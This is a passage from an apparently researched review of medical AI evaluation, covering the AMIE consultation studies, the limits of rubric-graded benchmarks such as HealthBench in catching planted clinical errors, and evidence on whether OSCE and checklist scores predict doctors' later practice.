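| Main study, by video | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in the first three | 98% | 90% |
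| Rubric score, overall | 83% | 68% |
| – history-taking | 86% | 78% |
| – observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| – clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
| – treatment plan | 79% | 67% |
| – communication | 85% | 68% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for the first three diagnoses. The evidence is weaker for diagnosis than for the rubrics, because the P value for the first-ranked diagnosis was 0.039 and the physicians usually ranked the correct diagnosis near the top.

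AMIE still made mistakes that a person in the room would probably have noticed. In one consultation, the actor moved the left knee when the right was the problem, and AMIE didn't remark on it. The assessors also found that it sometimes failed to warn the patient about danger signs.

### Were the physicians at a disadvantage?

#### Typing

An obvious objection to the first study, which Tu and colleagues accept, is that doctors rarely diagnose patients by live text chat. The physicians had two practice sessions, which were not meant to improve their performance, whereas AMIE's training was designed for such conversations. Tu and colleagues defend text chat on the grounds that most people use language models this way and that the comparison is fair when both sides are limited to it. They don't claim that the results represent ordinary medical practice, by video or otherwise.

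The 2026 pilot gives some idea of how much the typing mattered. These are the overall rubric scores:

| Pilot, 20 scenarios | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| AMIE | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |

The physicians scored 11 points higher when they could speak instead of type, while AMIE scored about one point higher. The effect was clearest in history-taking, where the physicians' score rose from 57.5% by text to 77.5% by audio, while AMIE's was 78.3% both times. This suggests that having to type accounted for nearly all of the physicians' shortfall in history-taking.

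This is only a pilot, and the uncertainty ranges for the physicians' text and video scores overlap. The grader was a Gemini model, from the same family as AMIE's models, and it worked from transcripts and the candidates' forms. Still, the result is plausible, and it fits the first study better than it may seem to, because physicians who type can ask enough to make a diagnosis possible and still skip questions that a rubric rewards.

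Text chat probably inflated AMIE's lead in the earlier studies, but it is unlikely to explain the whole lead. In the main video study, the physicians worked in a familiar medium and human assessors did the scoring, and AMIE still led by 15 points. Even when limited to text, AMIE scored 75% on the rubric, compared with 68% for the physicians by video.

#### Examination

Text chat also prevents a physical examination. Over video, a doctor can do part of one by asking a patient to press on her abdomen or hold out her arms. AMIE did this far more systematically than the physicians, and its largest lead on the rubrics was in examination. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians were following habits from the clinic, where they examine patients in person.

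It is less clear that the extra examination helped. AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate by text, where it couldn't see the patient, as by video. The researchers had added physical signs to the scenarios, and the rubrics gave points for finding them, but the patient's story was apparently enough to reach most of the diagnoses. A physician who skipped an arm test lost points for it, but the omission may have had no other effect. The researchers call for more work on whether such tests are worth the patient's time and effort. But AMIE also led on reasoning and treatment, so examination can't explain the whole gap.

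#### Long and fluent replies

AMIE's replies in the first study were significantly longer and better organized than the physicians'. Tu and colleagues concede that this may have raised its empathy scores, because a long reply looks as though someone took trouble over it. A physician typing under a 20-minute limit can't easily produce several tidy paragraphs at each turn.

Speech removes much of that advantage, and in the video study the actors' preference for AMIE was narrower. They preferred it for assessing and explaining their condition, but empathy and addressing their concerns showed no significant difference. They leaned towards the physicians for building rapport and partnership, but this difference was not significant either, though the paper's abstract presents it as a preference. The physicians kept their cameras off to match AMIE, which has no face, and the researchers acknowledge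 that this may have made it harder to build trust.

The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the change to speech alone, but the actors' preference for AMIE on nearly everything in the first study now seems partly due to the consultations being typed. The assessors who reviewed the video consultations still rated AMIE higher for empathy, 82% against 71%, so they and the actors were evidently responding to different things.

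It is also unclear whose opinions the actors represent. The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) calls them lay participants, but the paper itself describes them as medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners. The paper also acknowledges that someone with real symptoms might feel differently, especially about whether the doctor put them at ease, which is harder for an actor to judge than politeness.

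#### Blinding

Nobody told the actors or the specialists which consultations were AMIE's, but they could often have guessed. Tu and colleagues report that AMIE's writing style differed noticeably from the physicians', and in the video study its voice was audibly synthetic. A correct guess could raise or lower a rating, since some doctors distrust chatbots and others admire them. Guesses are least likely to distort the scores that depend least on taste, such as whether the list of diagnoses contains the right one, so those scores deserve more weight than the ratings.

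#### One settled answer

The writer of each scenario gives it a diagnosis. The actor knows the story and tells it consistently, and Tu and colleagues suspect that their actors described symptoms with more structure and detail than many patients would. AMIE was less accurate in a side test with software-simulated patients who had low English literacy. None of the scenarios was designed to test how a candidate handles a patient with several illnesses at once, which is common among older people.

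The mix of scenarios also differs from what a doctor sees in an ordinary week. Only ten of the 159 in the journal version were designed mainly around patients with no new worrying diagnosis, and AMIE's apparent lead on those was not significant. The researchers point out that assessment in primary care is mostly about ruling disease out. Because nearly all the scenarios involve a new worrying diagnosis, a system that always suspects disease will do well in this exam.

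Actors can't fake every sign of illness. The video study left out skin conditions for this reason, and its scores don't cover signs that actors can't produce. In separate automated tests on short clips, AMIE scored 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary flicking of the eyes that can point to a problem in the brain or inner ear, and 24% on tremor. Physicians didn't take those tests, so the results don't show how AMIE compares with them, but a live exam that relies on actors will tend to miss weaknesses of this kind.

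Google built AMIE and ran all of these studies, and it has not released the video system for others to test. The researchers have been fairly open about the problems, and they fixed the most serious one in the video study by letting physicians talk to their patients. Together the studies are good evidence that AMIE can interview a cooperative patient and name the likely disease at least as well as the primary care physicians who took part, but weaker evidence that it is kinder than a doctor. Nagda and colleagues write that the video system is not ready for real clinics.

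## Do rubric scores detect the errors that matter to clinicians?

A rubric score can mislead because the grader misjudged a criterion, or because no criterion covered what was wrong with the answer. Missing criteria look like the bigger problem, but grading mistakes are easier to measure, because a researcher can count how often two graders agree on the same answer.

### Agreement between graders

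OpenAI's main argument for using GPT-4.1 as a grader is that it agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another. This is less reassuring when physicians often disagree, as they can when judging broad qualities. Yang (2026) reviewed studies in which people evaluate health language models and concluded that the evaluation methods are not standardized enough.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) presents a general form on which clinicians rate ten qualities, such as accuracy and safety, on a four-point scale. According to Yesil (2026), in *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI*, 15 clinicians tried it on 250 pieces of text, images and video, most of them AI-generated. Two clinicians gave exactly the same rating only 31% to 53% of the time. Merging the ratings into broader categories raised agreement to between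 59% and 80%.

Most criteria in a HealthBench rubric are narrower than a general judgment of accuracy. Two people who disagree about whether an answer is "accurate" may still agree that it mentions giving fluids. In *GAPS*, a lung cancer benchmark, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a panel of three model graders with five senior clinicians on 1,691 similarly narrow criteria. The panel matched the clinicians' consensus 90% of the time.

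Raw agreement can flatter graders, because two graders who both answer "met" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the lung cancer study it was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57% of the criteria.

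*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as graders on 23,812 HealthBench verdicts. The two agreed on 85% of verdicts overall (kappa 0.71), but on only 71% of those for generic criteria, which many conversations share (kappa 0.31). Generic criteria leave more to the grader's judgement than specific ones, which can be checked against the text of the answer.

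Graders are fairly reliable when a criterion is specific, but their agreement doesn't show that the answer is safe. If a criterion only requires the answer to recommend paracetamol, two careful graders will correctly agree that the answer meets it, even if the recommended dose is dangerous.

### One planted error

Farrow and colleagues measured how often rubric scores detect clinical errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 HealthBench conversations and made copies with one clinical error each. The errors came from a list of 13 types, which the researchers had drawn from the medical literature and revised with clinicians.

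Two models first selected the types of error that could apply to each answer, since a dosage error, for example, is only possible in an answer that discusses medicines. Another model then inserted one error without reference to the rubric and left the rest of the answer unchanged. A program checked that the edit was small enough, and a further model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's care. Finally, the benchmark's usual grader scored the original and altered answers separately.

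The researchers did the same with HealthBench Professional and with LiveMedBench, which collects real cases from the internet and uses rubrics generated by a model.

Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, judged whether the planted errors could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers examined each of 117 HealthBench pairs, with the altered words highlighted. They said yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. In one pair, the original answer suggested pain relief "like acetaminophen or ibuprofen" for a child's ear infection. The altered version suggested aspirin, which both reviewers recognized as dangerous.

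"Could" is a lenient standard, and the reviewers agreed on whether it was met for 69% of pairs. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error: fabricated evidence, overconfidence, an unsupported extra diagnosis and needless urgency. On the other nine types, they agreed 84% of the time. In one case of fabricated evidence, the altered answer attached an invented study to a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would change nothing, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent.

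Rubric scores usually stayed the same when the error went in:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The paired AUROC in the last column measures how well the score separates the two versions. It is the share of pairs in which the original scores higher, plus half the share of ties, so 1 means the original always scores higher and 0.5 is chance. On HealthBench, the original scores higher in 31.1% of pairs and ties in 57.7%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.60. HealthBench Professional's AUROC is barely distinguishable from chance, probably in part because its rubrics have only about two criteria each.

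Even the 31% for HealthBench is probably too high. In 11% of pairs, the answer with the planted error scored higher. A few of these increases may be legitimate, because an answer that needlessly sends someone to hospital can meet a criterion about urgent care that the original missed. But many are presumably noise, since the grader scores each version separately and may mark a criterion differently even when the error didn't affect it. If noise lowers scores as often as it raises them, about 11 of the 31 percentage points are noise too. Subtracting them would leave HealthBench rubrics detecting about one planted error in five, and the same calculation gives about one in 30 for HealthBench Professional.

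The types of error differed enormously. The table shows the HealthBench results alongside the share of reviews that judged each type capable of changing the patient's care. (It leaves out failure to seek information, which had only six pairs.)

| Planted error | Pairs | Original scored higher | Could change care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 55 | 73% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 233 | 61% | 94% |
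| Missed contraindication | 44 | 57% | 94% |
| Too much urgency | 103 | 47% | 72% |
| Omitted step | 226 | 34% | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 118 | 31% | 78% |
| Overgeneralization | 211 | 20% | 67% |
| Wrong dose | 146 | 20% | 100% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 42 | 19% | 72% |
| Fabricated evidence | 436 | 19% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 73 | 18% | 67% |
| Wrong threshold | 228 | 16% | 100% |

The last column is based on only 18 reviews per error type, so small differences in it mean little. But the reviewers thought every wrong dose and wrong threshold they saw could change the patient's care, and these were among the errors the rubrics detected least often.

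Fabricated evidence is the most common type of error in the table and the one that worried reviewers least, but including it doesn't lower the overall result much. Without the four types on which the reviewers often disagreed, the original would still have scored higher in only about 34% of the remaining pairs.

Changing the grader helped a little. On a similar set of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the original answer higher in 40% of cases, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1. GLM 5.2 did so in 41%, but it also scored the altered answer higher in 17%. For all three graders, a tie was still the most common result.

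The quality of the original answers made more difference and, worryingly, the rubrics detected errors least often in the answers of the best model tested. The original scored higher in 31% of pairs when o3 wrote the answers, 39% for Kimi K3, which had a lower HealthBench score, and 47% for OpenBioLLM-70B, which had a much lower one. Answer length explains roughly 40% of the gap between models, because o3 wrote about twice as much as the others and errors in long answers are harder to catch. The researchers don't know what explains the rest.

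#### Could HealthBench still rank models by safety?

Farrow and colleagues planted the errors, so their study doesn't measure how often assistants make such errors on their own. A defender of HealthBench could also argue that the benchmark only has to compare models, and that even if its scores detect errors poorly, they might identify the safer model over thousands of conversations.

Rubric scores could in principle distinguish a safer assistant from a more dangerous one, but the difference could be too small to detect. Suppose one assistant makes a serious error in 5% of its answers and another in 10%, the rubrics detect a fifth of these errors, and each detected error lowers the answer's score by 0.20. The more dangerous assistant's average score would be only 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.002, lower. The standard error of a full HealthBench run may be more than twice that. A small advantage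 in thoroughness would also easily hide the difference.

### Why wrong doses get through

A physician writing a rubric for a question can list what a good answer needs, but not everything an answer might add. Each extra drug, interval or cut-off in a long answer could be wrong, and the rubric will probably mention few of them.

An answer can meet a criterion despite giving the wrong dose or threshold if the criterion doesn't specify the figure. For example, if a criterion rewards recommending simple pain relief, an answer that recommends 500 mg of paracetamol meets it, and so does one that recommends a hundred times as much. Similarly, an answer that advises someone to keep their blood pressure below 135/85 instead of 130/80 still meets a criterion that only requires setting a target.

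An absence criterion could penalize the overdose, but only if the physician thought to write one about that drug. Urgency is easier to anticipate because whether the user needs to see a doctor tonight is often the main point of the conversation, so the rubric is likely to cover it.

Farrow and colleagues tested whether one generic criterion, such as "contains no factual errors", would be enough to detect errors. They used 490 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible false one. They scored the answers with 12 generic criteria, and then with rubrics of about 29 criteria that mostly named specific facts.

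| Hardest false answers | Correct answer scored higher, generic criteria | Correct answer scored higher, specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as grader | 51% | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B as grader | 26% | 71% |

With generic criteria, the result depended heavily on the grader's knowledge. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, more often gave the higher score to the false answer than to the correct one. Specific criteria nearly eliminated the difference between the graders, because each criterion contained the relevant fact, so the grader only had to compare it with the answer.

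The researchers then removed the criteria that checked specific facts. The share of pairs in which GPT-4.1 scored the correct answer higher fell from 77% to 47%, and ties rose from 4% to 39%. This suggests that the rubrics distinguished correct answers mostly through those criteria.

This was close to the best case for rubrics because the models that wrote the specific criteria could see the research abstract behind each question, which contained much of what they needed to tell the answers apart. A physician writing for HealthBench has no such summary of what a future answer will get wrong. Simply writing more criteria doesn't help either, since Farrow and colleagues found that irrelevant ones didn't improve detection.

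The gap also matters for training, because teaching a model to raise its rubric score does not directly correct a wrong dose that no criterion covers.

### Checking facts outside the rubric

One remedy is to add criteria for errors that assistants are known to make. When Farrow and colleagues turned their error types into explicit criteria, the grader detected 91% of the fabricated evidence, 86% of the needless urgency and 62% of the wrong treatments in a HealthBench subset. But these criteria described exactly the errors the researchers had planted. The grader also often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

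The other remedy is to look things up. The researchers used a program that splits an answer into separate claims, turns each claim into a web search and checks whether the results support it. They ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. (They left out omissions, because a missing sentence contains no claim to check.)

The program selected the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and labeled it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of errors that the rubric had missed completely. It did particularly well on wrong doses, fabricated evidence and extra diagnoses, which rubrics detect poorly.

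However, it flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. If those flags were mistakes, the program would be of little use by itself, because clinicians would soon stop reading its flags. If 100 of 1,000 answers contained a serious error, the program would flag at least 78 of them, but also about 498 of the other 900, so only around one flagged answer in seven would have a serious error.

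Some of the flags may have been correct, though, because nobody had verified the original answers and o3 makes mistakes. If most were correct, the program would be much better than it looks and o3 much worse. Having clinicians check a sample of the flagged claims would help settle this and seems the obvious next experiment. The result shows that evidence from outside the rubric can reveal errors the rubric misses, but the program is not yet ready to grade answers.

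### Does it matter if the ranking stays the same?

Dixit and Hosseini report a more encouraging result for criteria that bundle several requirements. They split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same grader rescore the same answers.

Suppose a criterion worth 8 points is split into four criteria worth 2 points each, one for each warning sign an answer should mention. If the original criterion required at least one sign, an answer that mentions one gets 8 points before the split and 2 after. If it required all four, an answer that mentions three gets 0 points before the split and 6 after. Splitting should lower scores in the first case and raise them in the second. If the grader had become stricter or more lenient, both scores would move in the same direction.

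The scores moved as predicted. Splitting "at least one of" bundles lowered the average on the HealthBench Professional conversations that contained them by about 8 points out of 100 with one grader and 15.9 with another. Splitting "all of" bundles raised the average by 18.9 points on the conversations that contained them. The effects on the whole benchmark were much smaller, because many conversations have no bundle and the two effects partly cancel out. Across six models scored on the same conversations, splitting every bundle lowered scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points with one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 points with a second.

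The ranking of the six models did not change under either grader. The researchers also found no change in the ranking of four models on MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 mental health conversations, although splitting mostly raised scores there. Over half of its "at least one of" bundles are penalties, and splitting a penalty reduces the points an answer loses.

These results help answer one criticism of rubrics, because they suggest that the way physicians happened to group their requirements probably didn't determine which model came first. Bundling seems to shift all six models' scores by a similar amount, so a buyer choosing among them could ignore it.

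The reply is weaker when the score itself matters. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 beat the physicians by only 4.4 points. Physicians may be more likely than models to mention one item from a list and move on, in which case splitting the bundles would lower their scores more. They may also be better at choosing the item that matters. Dixit and Hosseini regraded only models' answers, so the effect of splitting on this comparison is unknown.

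They also say that the original scoring isn't necessarily wrong. A physician who writes "at least one of the following" may mean exactly that. If any of three drugs would be suitable, an answer that names one is sufficient, and splitting the criterion would penalize it for omitting the others.

A stable ranking doesn't rule out the problem that Farrow and colleagues found. Splitting a criterion only redistributes points among requirements that the physician already wrote down. If the rubric doesn't cover the dose, the original and split versions can produce identical rankings even though neither detects a wrong dose.

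Dixit and Hosseini also had five models look for other flaws in the HealthBench Professional rubrics. By majority vote, the models judged that the rubrics for 89% of conversations lacked a criterion that the user's question required. This fits the planted-error results, but it is weak evidence because no clinician checked the models' judgements, and the models often disagreed about which rubrics had which flaws. Their average kappas were 0.08 to 0.30, even though they agreed closely when grading answers.

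### Rare conversations

A rubric can detect a serious error and still barely change the benchmark's score. For example, only about 15 of HealthBench's 332 mental health conversations concern suicidal crisis. Even if every rubric worked perfectly, an assistant whose score on those 15 fell from 0.60 to 0 would lose only about 0.03 from its mental health score and about 0.002 from its overall HealthBench score.

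*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable*, listed among the publications of the US research organization RAND, recommends reporting results for each clinical area and each kind of failure, and comparing them with the performance of human experts. It also recommends stating how many conversations a benchmark contains in each area. This would at least let a crisis service see that HealthBench contains very few conversations relevant to its work.

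Even if reported separately, 15 conversations would be too few for a good test. The paper's scores come from a sample of only 500 conversations, and scores for suicidal crisis alone would be far less certain than scores for mental health as a whole. A service that wants to know how an assistant handles suicidal users needs many more such conversations. MentalHealthBench may be a better source, since it has nearly four times as many mental health conversations as HealthBench.

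### Do the criteria match the evidence?

Chen and colleagues object that HealthBench's physicians write and weight each criterion without giving a clear reason, and that nothing formally links the criteria to medical evidence. Medicine has established ways to rank evidence, such as GRADE, which guideline writers use to judge how far they can rely on the studies behind a recommendation. A HealthBench criterion might rest on several large trials or on one physician's habit, and the rubric does not distinguish between them.

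It is reasonable to worry that a rubric will reflect the habits of the physician who wrote it, because doctors' habits differ. The chatbot in the Bangalore study overprescribed in a way that was common locally. A physician with the same habit could write a rubric that rewards antibiotics for a cold, and even a perfectly accurate grader would then score the worse advice higher.

In GAPS, a model writes the criteria instead. It starts from a US guideline on lung cancer and the research behind it, looks for the strongest evidence first and records its sources. Each of the 92 questions has a rubric with about 12 criteria for good content and 7 for harmful content. The criteria for good content are ranked in three levels of importance, and a "must-have" criterion can include a specific threshold with its unit. Such a criterion should catch a wrong number in the main recommendation, but the rubric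 would miss one in a detail that the criteria leave out.

GAPS also scores an answer 0 if it contains a critical error, however good the rest is. In the chest pain example, this would stop answer C from scoring highest if its false reassurance about antacids counted as a critical error.

Reporting critical errors separately also revealed differences between models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost none, even on the hardest questions. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, triggered 3.3% of the criteria for critical errors on factual questions and 25% on questions where the evidence was thin or conflicting. There were only seven questions in the second group, so the 25% is a very rough estimate.

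Chen and colleagues are promoting their own benchmark, and they have shown less than their criticism of HealthBench might suggest. The 90% agreement with clinicians shows that the graders apply the GAPS criteria well, but not that those criteria are better than physician-written ones. The published set covers a single disease with an unusually detailed guideline. Guidelines may not directly answer many of the questions people ask a health assistant, such as whether to wake a sleeping child with a fever.

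Generating criteria automatically may not improve error detection either. Farrow and colleagues didn't test GAPS, but they found that the rubrics in LiveMedBench, which also came from a model, detected planted errors less often than the physician-written rubrics in HealthBench.

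## Do exam scores predict how doctors treat patients?

Licensing bodies have examined doctors with patient actors and checklists for decades, long enough for researchers to follow candidates into practice. Higher scores are modestly associated with better practice afterwards. In the largest studies, this link comes mainly from scores for talking to patients and handling critical decisions. Scores on the checklist of questions asked and examinations done, the part of the exam most like a HealthBench rubric, predicted almost nothing about later practice.

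### What doctors can do and what they do

*The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (Miller, 1990) sorts the ways of testing doctors into four levels, now known as Miller's pyramid: "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". A student who can list the causes of a headache has reached the first level. Working out the cause from a written case is the second, and finding it by interviewing an actor is the third. The fourth is what a doctor does with real patients when nobody is marking. Researchers often call the third level competence and the fourth performance. An OSCE tests skills only up to the third level, and *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) describes the fourth as largely uncharted in Miller's day.

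In *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991) tested the same Dutch family doctors at both levels. The doctors had agreed to let patient actors visit their practices, but didn't know when the actors would come or with what complaints. Each doctor saw four actors, who came about a tension headache, diarrhoea, a painful shoulder and a diabetes check-up. The doctors didn't spot an actor in any of the 156 visits. Five months later, 34 of them saw the same four cases at the medical school, played by actors they hadn't met. The researchers told them to do their best, that there was no time pressure, and that quality mattered, not quantity.

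After each consultation the actor recorded what the doctor had done. National guidelines listed the necessary and optional actions for each complaint, and the researchers counted any other action as superfluous.

| Average per doctor, four cases together | In practice | In the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary actions (of 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 |
| Optional actions (of 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
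| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The doctors did 49% more in the exam than in practice. Some of the extra actions were good medicine that they knew about but usually skipped. However, only 12 of the 27 extra actions were necessary and 11 were superfluous, even though nobody had asked the doctors to do as much as possible.

The general drop from exam to practice matters because the best doctors in one were not the best in the other. The correlation between a doctor's two total scores was −0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The researchers found a correlation of 0.45 using a different score, the share of a doctor's actions that were necessary divided by the time taken, and concluded that exams can predict practice if they take efficiency and time into account. This conclusion seems generous, because consultation time correlated at 0.49 by itself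 and the share of necessary actions hardly correlated at all. The result may show little more than that doctors who are quick in the exam are also quick in practice.

The study was small, so its result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3. Scoring each doctor on only four cases also gives noisy scores, which make any real relationship look weaker. In the diabetes case, the doctors did only 34% of the necessary actions in practice, but they explained that they would normally spread such a check-up over several visits, so some of the gap wasn't neglect.

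Rethans later helped to develop the Cambridge Model, which treats a doctor's performance as the product of competence, personal influences such as health, and system influences such as facilities and available time. An exam in a quiet room measures competence while holding the other two constant.

A more recent study from rural China shows how far the parts of a consultation can come apart. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, actors presented as patients with diabetes in 97 consultations at village clinics and township health centres. The clinicians completed an average of only 5 of the 29 recommended questions and examinations. Even so, 80% of those who offered a diagnosis recognized diabetes. Then only 34% of the treatments they proposed were correct. A checklist of questions would have been too harsh on these clinicians' diagnoses, and a diagnosis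 score would have been far too kind to their treatment. (The consultations by themselves can't separate clinicians who didn't know the right treatment from those who knew it and didn't give it.)

### Following candidates into practice

The best evidence on what exam scores predict comes from Canada. In the 1990s the Medical Council of Canada added a 20-case OSCE to the written exam required for a medical licence. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed all 3,424 doctors who took the OSCE between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. Over an average of six and a half years, regulators received 1,116 complaints about these doctors and upheld 696.

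| Part of the exam | How candidates were tested | Reliability | Complaint ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision-making | written cases | 0.64 | 1.51 |
| Communication | patient actors | 0.41 | 1.38 |
| Medical knowledge | multiple choice | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| Problem-solving | written answers after seeing the actor | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Data acquisition | patient actors, checklist | 0.66 | 0.98 |

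The complaint ratio compares doctors whose scores were two standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between a candidate ahead of 16% of the others and one ahead of 84%. A ratio of 1.38 means the lower scorers had 38% more upheld complaints per year of practice. The ratios for problem-solving and data acquisition are indistinguishable from 1, so those scores had no detectable relationship with complaints.

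Noise can't explain why the checklist predicted complaints so poorly. The checklist was more reliable than the communication score, meaning it would rank the same candidates more consistently if they faced different cases. The communication score rested on only three or four cases. The 95% range for the checklist's complaint ratio, 0.83 to 1.16, also leaves little room for a large effect.

Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the decision-making score succeeded because its questions focused on the points in each case where doctors tend to make mistakes and a mistake could affect the patient, and because candidates lost marks both for leaving out the right action and for choosing a wrong one. The checklist covered what a thorough doctor would ask, whether or not the answer would change anything.

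These differences between groups of doctors are useful, but they are weak grounds for judging an individual doctor. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication scores had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 doctors a year, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter. Most doctors in the bottom quarter therefore went years without an upheld complaint.

Complaints also measure some parts of care more than others. More than half of the upheld complaints were about attitude or communication, which gave the communication score an advantage as a predictor. That score also predicted complaints about the quality of care, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the decision-making score.

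#### Prescriptions, screening and emergency visits

In a companion report, *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2009) compared exam scores with 12 measures of safety and quality in the doctors' practices. Most of the measures came from Quebec's health records. Communication scores were related to six of the 12 and data acquisition checklist scores to one. For every two-standard-deviation increase in a doctor's communication score, women aged 50 to 69 were 28% more likely to get a screening mammogram, and patients who had stayed on a new blood pressure drug for two months were 20% less likely to stop taking it in the next four.

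The result closest to a patient outcome concerns asthma. Among 1,960 patients with uncontrolled asthma, those whose doctor had scored two standard deviations higher on decision-making had 36% fewer emergency visits over the next six months. No other part of either exam, including the parts with patient actors, predicted emergency visits. About five of the report's roughly one hundred comparisons would look significant by chance, so any one of these links could be a fluke. The asthma result is at least plausible, because the decision-making cases tested how doctors decide on treatment.

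One of the six links with communication scores was to worse care, as male doctors with higher scores prescribed antibiotics for viral infections more often. Perhaps doctors who are good at pleasing an actor are also good at pleasing a patient who wants antibiotics, although the pattern didn't appear among female doctors. *Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examinations and performance in future practice* (Wenghofer and Boulet, 2022) reviews this research and says that no study found a negative relationship, even though it cites the 2009 report, which found this one.

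#### Other tests of the same idea

The OSCE seems to predict other doctors' judgements of care better than it predicts complaints, but the evidence rests on few cases. In *Doctor scores on national qualifying examinations predict quality of care*, Wenghofer, Klass and colleagues (2009) studied 208 of the Ontario doctors whom the regulator had picked at random for a records inspection and interview. The inspectors judged the care of 15 unacceptable. Doctors in the bottom quarter on the OSCE had about four times the odds of failing the inspection, but with so few failures the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 14 times. The written exam predicted failure nearly as well, and adding the OSCE to it didn't significantly improve the prediction.

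Kain, Wiebe and colleagues (2020) followed 3,404 doctors in Alberta for *Does Pass/Fail on Medical Licensing Exams Predict Future Physician Performance in Practice?* According to Wenghofer and Boulet, only the written exam predicted complaints in that study. The study counted every complaint, however minor, which may have hidden a link between exam results and more serious complaints.

British evidence is more favorable to the OSCE. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, tests some of the doctors it investigates. *Are the General Medical Council's Tests of Competence fair* compared 95 of these doctors with 376 volunteers. The two groups differed by only 0.21 standard deviations on the knowledge test, but by 1.53 on the OSCE. So an OSCE can pick up serious problems that a knowledge test misses. But these doctors were already under investigation when they took it, and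 having their careers at stake may have made them perform worse in front of an examiner than the volunteers did.

A US study of 9,340 doctors supports the finding on communication. In *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023), doctors who had fallen below the target for professionalism and communication in their last year of training were more likely to receive patient complaints in their first year of practice. These ratings came from training programmes, not a one-day exam, so the Canadian result is less likely to be peculiar to one test.

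None of these studies can show whether passing an exam makes a doctor safe, because people who fail don't normally get to practise. In the Canadian study, 52 doctors never passed the OSCE but got licences while the rules were changing. At the average rate, they would have had only about ten upheld complaints in total, too few to learn much from. Wenghofer and Boulet, who had been interim director of assessment at the Medical Council, still consider the evidence for the exams reasonably strong. Canada has since dropped the OSCE, and the two suggest comparing doctors who took it with those who didn't.

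### Checklists and experts' overall ratings

The Canadian checklist's failure is consistent with earlier research comparing checklists with overall ratings, in which an expert watches the candidate and gives a general judgement. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), medical students, trainee family doctors and experienced family doctors interviewed patient actors. The experienced doctors scored lower on the checklist than the students and trainees, but examiners gave them higher overall ratings.

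The likely reason is that experienced doctors ask fewer questions because they need fewer. In an invented station, the patient has headaches and the checklist has 20 items worth a point each. An experienced doctor hears that the pain feels like a tight band and comes on after long days at work. She asks half a dozen questions to rule out anything dangerous, explains what she thinks it is and scores 9 points. A student who has memorized every headache question in the textbook asks 35 of them and scores 15 points, possibly without any idea of what is wrong. The checklist records that the student asked about stress, but not that the patient hesitated before answering and the student moved on to the next question.

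Candidates can work out that if an irrelevant question loses no marks, it is always worth asking another until time runs out, and they do change their behaviour according to how they think examiners will score them. Doctors in the Dutch study took more than twice as many superfluous actions under exam conditions, as one would expect if they were trying to collect points, although some may have been careful because someone was watching. In a clinic, asking everything uses up time, and each unnecessary question or test can turn up something that leads to another.

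*Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* raises the concern that a candidate can pick up many marks on a checklist, miss something essential and still pass the station. A rubric has the same fault when it gives 0.83 to an answer that doesn't mention the ambulance.

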